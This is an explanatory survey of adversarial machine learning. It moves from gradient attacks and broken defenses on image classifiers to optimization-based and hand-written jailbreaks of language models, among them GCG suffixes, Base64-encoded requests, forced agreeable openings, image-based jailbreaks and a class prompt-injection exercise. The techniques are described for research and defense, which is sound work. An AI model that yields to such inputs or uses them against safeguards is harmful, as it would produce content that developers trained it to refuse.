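# How attack-and-defense research on image classifiers carried over to jailbreaks of language models

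## How attacks and defenses were studied on image classifiers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs designed to make a trained model fail. For about ten years, the field mainly studied image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers altered pictures too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifiers mislabeled them. Other researchers proposed defenses, but better attacks defeated most of them. From 2023, many of the same people turned to language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the field at first treated attacks on language models like attacks on image classifiers, so the methods are easiest to understand in their original setting.

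### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each color at each pixel. Much of this research used CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, which makes a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier, usually a neural network, combines these numbers with its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for each class.

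The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on a given picture. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so it is near zero when that probability is near one and large when the probability is small. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each number changes. Training repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them slightly to lower the loss.

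An attacker leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, computes the gradient with respect to the picture, and uses it to change the pixels in the direction that makes a wrong output more likely. The result is an adversarial example, an input optimized to make a trained model give an output it should not. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who worked on all three of the audits described below, showed a well-known case in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but labels a second version, which looks the same to a person, as guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini granted that nobody is going to carry out this particular attack in practice, but he worried about how easily anyone could produce such an error. He traced that discovery to *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, a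 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues.

### The attack as an optimization problem

Without some limit the exercise is empty, since an attacker could swap the cat for a real picture of guacamole. Researchers therefore set a perturbation bound, a limit on how far the attacked image may differ from the original. The usual bound on CIFAR-10 is 8/255: each color value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may move up or down by at most 8. (Some find this too generous to the attacker; *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that simple detectors catch changes of that size.)

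Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximization. Let $x$ be the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss, and $S$ the set of changes that the bound permits. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Their algorithm for it, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one update:

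$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of $L$ with respect to each pixel value. The function sgn reduces each slope to its sign, plus or minus one, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the bound back to the edge.

A toy classifier with two weights is simple enough to work through one attack step by hand. Suppose a picture has two pixels, with brightness 0.50 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier computes the score $z = 4x_1 - 3x_2$ and labels the picture "cat" whenever $z$ is positive. The score is $2.0 - 1.8 = 0.2$, so the label is "cat". The logistic function turns that score into a probability of 0.55, and the loss is $-\ln 0.55$, or 0.60. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is $(0.55 - 1) \times (4, -3)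 = (-1.80, 1.35)$. The attacker follows its signs to increase the loss, darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. A step of 8/255, about 0.031, changes the pixels to (0.469, 0.631). The score falls to about −0.02, the label is no longer "cat", and the loss rises to 0.70. Another step in the same direction would leave the permitted region, and the projection would undo it.

The score moved by 0.031 times the sum of the sizes of the weights, 4 + 3. For a real picture, that sum has thousands of terms. With 3,072 inputs and weights of average size 0.1, the same invisible step would shift a linear classifier's score by about 9.6, which largely explains the guacamole label.

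A neural network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. It may still stop at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The evidence was good, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

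### Adversarial training

The same paper turned the attack into a defense. Adversarial training means training on attacked pictures with their correct labels, and the whole procedure fits in one line:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by looking for the worst permitted change to each picture, and the defender solves the outer minimum by looking for weights that keep the average loss low despite those changes. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each batch of training pictures (seven steps of size 2, within a bound of 8) and then updates the weights using the altered pictures. Zico Kolter and Mądry taught the subject in a 2018 tutorial.

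If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low value of this expression would guarantee that no permitted change fools the network. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a stronger attack might still find a change that does. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way correctly classified 87.3% of clean test pictures and 45.8% of pictures attacked with twenty PGD steps. With ordinary training, the same architecture scored 95.2% on clean pictures. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

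### The cycle and three audits

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, because the attack must compute several gradients before each update of the weights, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Many researchers looked for defenses with smaller drawbacks. An attack-then-defend cycle followed, in which someone would publish a defense, a stronger attack would break it, and a new defense would take its place.

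Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded every one. A detector flags attacked pictures rather than trying to label them correctly. One of the ten gave the network an extra class for adversarial examples. On pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of the extra class. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the defended network itself, it succeeded every time, with changes to the pictures only about 10% larger than before. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

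The next audit, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It found that seven of them owed their good results to "obfuscated gradients". Adversarial examples still existed, but the attack algorithm had no usable slope to follow. Some of these defenses passed the image through a filter that has no gradient. Others altered the image at random, so a gradient from one run was wrong for the next. A few chained together so many computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded.

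Athalye and colleagues had a remedy for each. When a filter $g$ returns nearly the picture it received, the attacker can run the filter as usual to get the classifier's output and, for the gradient alone, treat it as if it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

When a defense makes random alterations, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. When it uses a long chain of steps, the attacker changes variables to avoid the part where the gradient explodes. These methods broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. The other two of the nine defenses were forms of adversarial training. Mądry's version kept 47% accuracy, about what its inventors had claimed, and a variant kept 15% under a tighter limit on how much the attacker could change the image.

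The 2018 paper also lists signs that an attack is broken: many small steps do no better than one large step, random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, or an attack with no bound sometimes fails even though it could turn the whole image gray. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines the three kinds of obfuscated gradient.

Evaluation practice improved, but new defenses kept failing. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of defenses tested against such attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had been tested this way, and broke all thirteen. Most ended up no more robust than a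 baseline model.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defenses. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes in the image then make the output jump, so the gradient carries no information. The defense was designed to do this, two years after the audit of obfuscated gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the published tests could not support the ideas behind the defenses, but did not claim that the ideas were worthless.

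A later case comes from Carlini's talk, in which he discussed a defense published that same year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top conference in computer security. The defended classifier was right on 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. When he ran the inventors' own attack code on a subset, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. He reversed the sign of the step, a one-character change, and accuracy fell to 5%. In the two-pixel example, the inventors' mistake would amount to stepping from a score of 0.20 to 0.42, deeper into "cat", and taking the result for robustness. Carlini offered this as a single anecdote, but the paper had passed peer review on a problem that thousands of earlier papers had studied.

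### What survived, and where it stands in 2026

Adversarial training survived, and researchers can now track its progress on a common benchmark. AutoAttack, from 2020, runs four attacks in sequence with no settings to tune. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on it. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, while the RobustBench team argues that a standard attack gives accurate estimates of robustness as long as the leaderboard restricts which kinds of model may enter. The team also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, in case researchers start designing defenses specifically to withstand AutoAttack.

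Scores under attack vary widely in a late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard. At a bound of 8/255, an ordinary network scores 0.00%. Three proposed defenses score below 1%, k-Winners-Take-All scores 18.50%, Mądry's network scores 44.04%, and the best entry scores 65.87%.

In July 2026 the highest accuracy under attack was 75.28%, with 93.6% on ordinary pictures, according to Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard in *VanillaBench* (2026). The survey has no entries later than 2024, so a better network may exist outside it. The top result used *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that thins out a network's internal features after robust training. More recent gains are small. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for instance, an image-generating model helps raise one adversarially trained network from 67.31% to 67.86%. The protocol has hardly changed.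 *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still uses PGD and AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and reports about 50% for a small network trained with a method that needs little compute.

Carlini called this a plateau, which overstates the slowdown a little. The best score rose by about 22 points between Mądry's network and late 2020, and by about 9 points since. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a handful of people tried to label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the best network of the time had got wrong. Assuming they would have got the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy is about 90%. By that estimate, the record is about 15 points below human accuracy, compared with about 25 points below 100%. Robust networks are also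 less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel finds that those on this track are on average 12 points behind the best ordinary classifier, and the record holder is about 6 points behind.

Randomized smoothing, the other defense that held up, comes with a proof. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in 2019. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the network label them all, and uses the majority label. A small change to the picture hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has probability $p$ under that noise, no change with Euclidean length below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, this bound is 0.64.

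The defender can only estimate $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point to the heavy computation that certificates of this general kind require, and to the wide gap between the robustness they can prove and the robustness that attacks suggest. Other work on certificates uses networks whose output, by construction, cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, and *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks to a billion parameters.

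### Terms for language models

A language model is a neural network that reads a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and writes by choosing one token after another. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Refusal training is additional training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives the model and that gets it to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in data, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads for an innocent user.

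### Five habits

Researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models brought five working habits. One is to write down a threat model before testing anything, stating what the attacker wants, what it knows, what it may change and how much computation it can use. In the usual threat model for CIFAR-10, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows every weight (white-box access), may change each color value by up to 8/255, and can take as many gradient steps as the attack needs. A threat model this specific makes it possible to show that a defense's claim is false. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under the threat model its inventors had chosen, so nobody could object that they had changed it.

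Researchers who study image classifiers expect an attack to be a program. Nasr and colleagues note that this is unusual in computer security, where people find most new attacks through their own ingenuity; on images, algorithms that needed little computation broke defenses far more reliably than any person could. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense works. The attack programs also need checking. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on a scale where 100% matches the best known result. APGD, a component of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

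Hiding a model's weights offers limited protection because attacks can transfer, meaning they can succeed on a model other than the one they were optimized against. An attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and try the resulting examples on the real target. The accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell to 64.2% on examples made on a separately trained copy, compared with 45.8% under direct attack. Examples made on an ordinarily trained copy did little harm, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

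The fourth habit is to assume that the attacker knows the defense, an old rule in cryptography. A fixed list of old attacks, called a static attack set, cannot show how a new defense would hold up against such an attacker. A computer can do the searching, but a person has to study the defense and decide what the search should maximize. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses in the 2020 audit.

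Last, the score is automatic. The attack success rate on images is the share of test pictures for which the attack finds a wrong label within the bound $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) \neq y \;\text{ and }\; \|x_{\mathrm{adv}} - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\right].$$

Here $D$ is the test set and $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the attacked version of $x$. The dataset includes the correct labels, so a computer can score ten thousand attacks without human inspection by comparing labels and measuring distances.

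## The researchers and courses that carried the methods across

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked for years on attacks and defenses for image classifiers. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, he said he had thought he was "finally out" of the subject. GCG, the search algorithm for jailbreaks that he and his colleagues had published that summer, brought him back to it.

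### Carnegie Mellon

Much of Kolter's image work had been on defenses that come with a proof, such as randomized smoothing. An earlier one came from Eric Wong, then his doctoral student. Nobody could compute exactly which outputs a large network produces across all permitted versions of a picture, so Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, enclosed those outputs in a larger set with a simpler shape. If every point in the larger set gives the right label, so does every permitted version of the picture. On handwritten digits, they trained a network with a provable error below 5.8% when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

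Kolter taught the tutorial with Aleksander Mądry in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Their slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, start with a picture of a pig that a classifier labels "airliner" after the attacker adds a little calculated noise. They give security, safety and "ML Alignment" as reasons to care about such errors, five years before anyone ran GCG on a chatbot. They also list ways to attack a model without access to its weights. In the closing slides, Mądry and Kolter call for "more of a worst-case mindset" and for adaptive evaluation. They set aside the question of which changes an attacker may make to an input, though they called it important. For pictures they could start with small changes to the pixels, but a request typed into a chatbot has no obvious equivalent.

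Zou, Wang and colleagues reused the tutorial's pig to open *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which retells the story of GCG for a general audience. The text still contains an editing note about adding a picture of "the flying pig" and perhaps a link to "my and Aleks Madry's tutorial".

Kolter's partners at Carnegie Mellon were Matt Fredrikson, a fellow professor, Andy Zou, a doctoral student, and Zifan Wang, a former student. Fredrikson had attacked image classifiers in 2020 with colleagues from the university's security institute, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. The four used similar methods on a Meta chatbot whose weights anyone could download. While they were discussing the result, Wang decided to try the same attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked. Fredrikson said they had not set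 out to attack commercial models.

Kolter's response to a failed attack shows most clearly what they brought from image research. GCG did poorly against Anthropic's Claude 2, but a little manual engineering still broke the model. Kolter reasoned that a good optimizer should always do at least as well as a person, so he blamed the poor result on his own optimizer rather than crediting Anthropic's training. Audits of image defenses had rested on the same suspicion that when an attack fails, the attack may be too weak.

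Kolter also borrowed Mądry's explanation for why attacks transfer from one model to another. Mądry had argued that image classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that mean nothing to people but help a classifier label new pictures correctly. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures would learn the same patterns, so an attack on one would work on the other. Kolter thought suffixes most likely transfer because language models train on much the same text, though he said this was a hypothesis. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has since backed a project in which he trains a collection of language models to find out how far attacks transfer between them.

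Kolter was gloomy about defenses, saying that ten years of work on images had brought little or no progress. RobustBench scores did rise over that period, but he was judging defenses by whether anyone would choose to use them. He said nobody does, because they reduce ordinary performance so much.

### Gray Swan and OpenAI

Fredrikson and Kolter went on to found Gray Swan, which tests AI systems and sells protection for them. Fredrikson is its chief executive and Kolter its chief scientist, according to Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*. The company raised $40 million in May 2026. According to its announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), 11 recent system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) cite its evaluations.

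The products follow the attack-then-defend cycle closely. Shade automatically attacks a customer's models, and Cygnal monitors a running system and blocks dangerous behavior. Both learn from Arena, a standing competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models and which has produced over a million recorded attacks. Research on images had little use for such a crowd, because programs found the adversarial examples. The company was founded by the inventors of GCG, yet it collects attacks from people on this scale, which suggests that optimization alone does not find every attack its customers need to know about.

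Kolter also has a say in which models OpenAI releases. OpenAI (2024) announced in August that he was joining its board, citing among other things his work on guaranteed robustness and on automated attacks against language models. A month later he became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that chief executive Sam Altman left the committee at the same time and that it gained the authority to delay a model's launch until safety concerns are resolved.

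In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight central to their agreements with OpenAI over its new corporate structure. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel…*, notes that California's memorandum names only Kolter and the attorney general himself. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held up a release, since its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how it uses its power. He still chaired it when the OpenAI Foundation announced in 2026 that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, would join. While Kolter oversees safety at OpenAI, it also uses the platform of his own company, Gray Swan.

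Only some of the concerns he listed for O'Brien are ones an image researcher would have. One was that an AI agent could read malicious text on the internet and leak data as a result, which is prompt injection. He saw no real analogue in traditional security for others, such as whether a model makes a malicious user much more capable of designing a biological weapon.

### Other research groups

Nicholas Carlini started his doctorate on buffer overflows, a classic flaw in ordinary software, and then went on to break image defenses more persistently than anyone else. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview with Cognitive Revolution, he said that nearly all of his attacks consist of choosing a quantity to maximize and a method for maximizing it. He said the simplest quantity usually works best because it is easy to see what went wrong when the attack fails.

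Carlini had studied how language models memorize their training data years earlier, but his attacks on refusal training began with images. Some language models accept an image along with text, and an attacker can use gradients to adjust the image's pixels, just as with a classifier. In *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini maximized the probability that the model's reply begins with "OK". Ordinary image attacks worked on these models unmodified, while the text attacks available at the time mostly failed on text-only models.

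That meant either the attack was bad or the model was safe. To find out which, Carlini and his colleagues built test cases they could solve by brute force, so they knew a working input existed. The text attacks failed on these cases too, so their failure was not evidence of safety. The group conjectured that better text attacks would succeed. GCG soon did, and Carlini and Milad Nasr were among its six inventors.

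Nasr later led *The Attacker Moves Second*, which evaluates language-model defenses under the old rule that the attacker knows the defense. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, who led the 2020 audit of thirteen image defenses, also worked on that paper. His group also helped build *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for prompt injection. Researchers can add attacks designed for a particular defense instead of relying on a static set.

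Randomized smoothing was the main method that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania carried over from image classifiers. Wong had joined the faculty there after a doctorate with Kolter and a postdoctoral position with Mądry at MIT. Alexander Robey was writing a dissertation on robust deep learning under Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, an engineer who works on control systems and robots. The four proposed *SmoothLLM* (2023), a defense that makes random changes to many copies of a prompt and goes with the majority result. According to his own short biography, Robey received his doctorate in 2024, became a postdoctoral researcher with Kolter and joined Gray Swan as an affiliate.

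Francesco Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko, who worked together at EPFL in Lausanne, carried random search and the public leaderboard over from image classifiers to language models. Their *Square Attack* (2020) changes a random patch of the picture, keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error, and tries again, all without a gradient. With Nicolas Flammarion, they used the same idea on the tokens of an adversarial suffix in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). The RobustBench leaderboard became the model for JailbreakBench, which they built with the Pennsylvania group and others.

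Leo Schwinn, at the Technical University of Munich, had also studied attacks on robust image classifiers, and he carried adversarial training over to language models. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which can be changed by tiny amounts, unlike the token itself. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Schwinn and colleagues (2024) use gradients to shift these numbers, much as PGD shifts pixels, and train the model to refuse anyway.

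Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, followed a similar path. Her group had made physical objects that fool image classifiers, and some of these objects are now in the Science Museum in London. By late 2023 she was testing language models, and in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* she concluded, like Kolter, that attacks had advanced enormously and defenses hardly at all.

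### From lecture hall to lecture hall

Universities began teaching the image work early. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course on the science of deep learning, presents adversarial examples as a reason to doubt that networks that do well on benchmarks are ready for use. Another MIT lecture from that period describes the cycle of attack and defense as an "arms race". Gu (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, built a lecture directly on the NeurIPS tutorial.

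Harvard's CS 2881r, an AI safety seminar that Boaz Barak taught in fall 2025, covered both adversarial robustness and jailbreaks in its third week. The first reading was the paper by Carlini's group on attacking models through images and text. Ege Cakar, a student who wrote an account of the class, saw the paper as a natural extension of the older research on computer vision. Students also read work on extracting training data from a language model, two chapters of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, and a RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights from theft.

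Adversarial examples, which in 2018 were taught in a course on how neural networks learn, are taught at Harvard as part of computer security. Barak's own lecture was mostly about older systems. He went through the history of MD5, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. Researchers found a partial weakness in it in 1993 and a complete break in 2004. People dismissed the early results as academic, but in 2012 investigators discovered spyware that used the flaw to forge a Microsoft certificate. Barak told the class that any published attack is only a lower bound on what is possible.

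Carlini, by then at Anthropic, gave a guest lecture in the same session. He taught GCG as the successor to the attack through images, and said researchers had known about transfer for twenty years from much simpler classifiers. He said cryptographers call a system secure if an attack needs about $2^{128}$ attempts, and joked that machine learning researchers call a defense secure if the attack needs two. When a student asked whether language models would prove as hard to defend as image classifiers, he said he thought the problem was still very hard but somewhat more tractable, partly because an attacker usually has no direct access to the gradients.

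The students then tried their own attack. They hid text inside a factual question, told the model to ignore that text, and had a program learn which wording would still make the model answer "42". Plain commands failed, but the program's choices improved steadily with feedback. Letting the model reason longer before answering helped less than the students had hoped.

### Jailbreaks that owe nothing to images

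People were jailbreaking chatbots before any of these groups began studying them. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were posting online prompts that got around its refusals, often by asking it to play a character without rules. They wrote these prompts by hand and improved them by trial and error, without using gradients or defining a threat model. Carlini treats this as a separate kind of attack, closer to manipulating a person than to optimizing an input.

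The companies that build the models had started even earlier, with red teaming, in which a developer has people attack its own system to find faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published 38,961 attacks that Anthropic had collected from paid workers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had one model write test questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Zou and colleagues describe GCG as the first automated jailbreaking method. This is true only in a narrow sense, because DeepMind's automated search and the attacks through images came earlier, though neither produced text that reliably overcame refusal training.

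The best-known explanation of why hand-written jailbreaks work also came from outside research on image classifiers. In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) trace these jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. The first, which they call "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can set these aims against each other. For example, a user can tell the model to start its answer with a particular cheerful opening. If the model follows that instruction, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation.

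The second weakness is "mismatched generalization". A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its refusal training covers. A large model may have learned to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, without having seen refusals of requests in that form. It can then interpret a harmful request in Base64, but its refusal training does not carry over to it. Wei and colleagues used both weaknesses to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. At least one attack worked for every harmful request in a set drawn from the developers' own red teaming.

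The adversarial-example view leaves out several things about jailbreaks. The older theory concerns how small a change to an input can cause an error, but a jailbreak can be a long, readable text that resembles no innocent input. A classifier that mislabels an image as guacamole has made an error, whereas a jailbroken model does something it was already able to do. Kolter made that point when he said that refusal training plasters over harmful knowledge without erasing it.

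Mismatched generalization also implies that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak, since it can interpret more kinds of disguised requests. Song similarly reported that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on ordinary tests but could be more vulnerable under attack, possibly because it follows instructions better.

Wei and colleagues say less about suffixes that look like gibberish. Competing objectives explain why it helps to force an agreeable opening, as GCG tries to do, but not why one meaningless string achieves this and another does not, or why the same string works on a model from a different company. Non-robust features remain the more promising explanation for both.

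Automated searches sometimes find the same jailbreaks that users find by hand. Kolter's search, which began from a row of exclamation points, repeatedly produced a readable phrase telling the model to write the opposite afterwards, a trick users had already discovered. Kolter found this somewhat hopeful because it suggested that far fewer attacks may work than there are possible strings.

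## Jailbreaking a language model by optimization

PGD, the standard attack on image classifiers, needs an input it can change in small steps and a loss that shows whether each step helped. Neither is directly available when attacking a language model through text. Researchers found good enough substitutes for both in the summer of 2023.

### Why pixel gradients do not carry over

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a small amount, such as 8/255, but can change a token only by replacing it with another. The loss does have a gradient with respect to a token's embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts it, so an attacker can optimize the embedding directly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced GCG, describes such attacks as relatively trivial. However, a public chatbot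 accepts only text, and the optimized embedding doesn't match any token. Rounding it to the nearest real token seldom produces a working attack because, as Kolter explained, the distances between embeddings are a poor guide to which token to use.

Images also give the attacker far more possible inputs than text does. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, attacked a model that converts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into the equivalent of 32 tokens. By their count, there are about $10^{362507}$ possible pictures of that size, compared with $10^{128}$ sequences of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary. Nobody could search all of either set, but the larger one probably contains far more inputs that jailbreak the model.

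The other obstacle is choosing a goal to optimize. A classifier fails when it gives a wrong label, and one formula measures how close it is to doing so. A harmful answer can take countless forms, and a judge needs to see the answer before scoring it. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out that optimizing the judge's score directly would require generating the answer token by token and then carrying the gradient back through every one of those runs of the model. They instead used a proxy objective, a simpler goal of making the answer begin with a chosen harmful string, which takes a single run to check. They found that a model that begins its answer this way tends to continue with harmful text without further help.

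Attacking refusal training is in one respect easier than attacking older text classifiers. An attacker who edits a film review to fool a program that labels reviews positive or negative can easily change what the review means, and then the new label is not a mistake. Researchers therefore restricted themselves to changes such as swapping in synonyms. No addition to a harmful request should make a harmful answer acceptable, so an attacker can append anything, including gibberish. Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody had built a reliable attack earlier partly because researchers were used to problems where adding gibberish would not show that the classifier had made a mistake.

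### Text attacks before GCG

Several groups had already found ways to make some use of gradients on text. HotFlip (2017) uses the fact that each token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens corresponds to a one-hot vector, a list of $V$ numbers with a one in the token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. If the attacker treats the ones and zeros as continuous, the loss has a gradient with $V$ entries, one for each token that could stand in that position. HotFlip replaces the current token with the one that, according to the gradient, would reduce the loss most.

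In 2019, researchers working on universal triggers searched for one short sequence that causes errors on many different inputs, so that an attacker would not have to search again for each input. Sequences found on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also worked on a larger version.

AutoPrompt (2020) added a step that runs the model on several of the tokens the gradient ranks best and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. It does this because a gradient describes tiny changes, and swapping a whole token is a big one. ARCA (2023) improves the candidates by computing the gradient at several possible tokens instead of only at the current one. In one set of three-token prompts that ARCA found on GPT-2 to elicit toxic output, about half also worked on a much larger OpenAI model.

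GBDA (2021) assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position and adjusts those probabilities by gradient descent, instead of swapping tokens. To make this possible, it uses the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of random draws. After the optimization, it draws actual tokens from the resulting probabilities.

### June 2023: text attacks fail and images succeed

Carlini and colleagues ran the ARCA and GBDA attacks against three models. GPT-2 had not been trained to chat or to refuse requests. A version of Meta's LLaMA could chat but had no refusal training, and Vicuna, built on LLaMA, had been fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. The attacker could alter up to 30 tokens and had to make the model produce a specific toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The researchers checked whether an attack had worked by searching the output for the phrase.

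The chat format made this harder than the tasks researchers had designed the algorithms for. A chatbot's software inserts a marker between the user's message and the model's reply, so the attacker no longer controls the last tokens before the answer. ARCA still succeeded against GPT-2 in 67% of cases when the adversarial tokens came before the user's question, and in 84% when they came after it. Against Vicuna, the rates were 6% and 8%, respectively. GBDA succeeded in at most 1% of cases.

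The brute-force test described earlier, which showed that the attacks were weak, relied on rare continuations. A language model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it may close a bracket instead if the text before "Barack" opens one in the right place. Carlini and colleagues tried up to a million preceding sequences for each of many such words and used the rare continuations that appeared as test cases. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA still solved only 30.6%.

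They ran this test only on GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of compute. The continuations were harmless. The result does not prove that some short text would make Vicuna misbehave.

In language models that also accept images, a second network converts the image into embeddings that the language model processes as if they were tokens, so gradients can be computed from the reply back to the pixels. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for at most 500 steps on three openly available systems, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. The attack succeeded every time. They described LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other two, but the average image changes they reported differ by a factor of only three to five.

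Qi and colleagues, who had published a similar attack slightly earlier, optimized one picture to make a model produce 66 derogatory sentences about a few groups of people. More surprisingly, when they showed the model that picture together with unrelated harmful requests, including requests about violent crime, it complied with many that it normally refused. In one demonstration, the picture was a photograph of a panda with each color value altered by at most 16/255. Optimizing 32 text tokens instead, using AutoPrompt's algorithm with the same loss and number of steps, took about 12 times as much computation.

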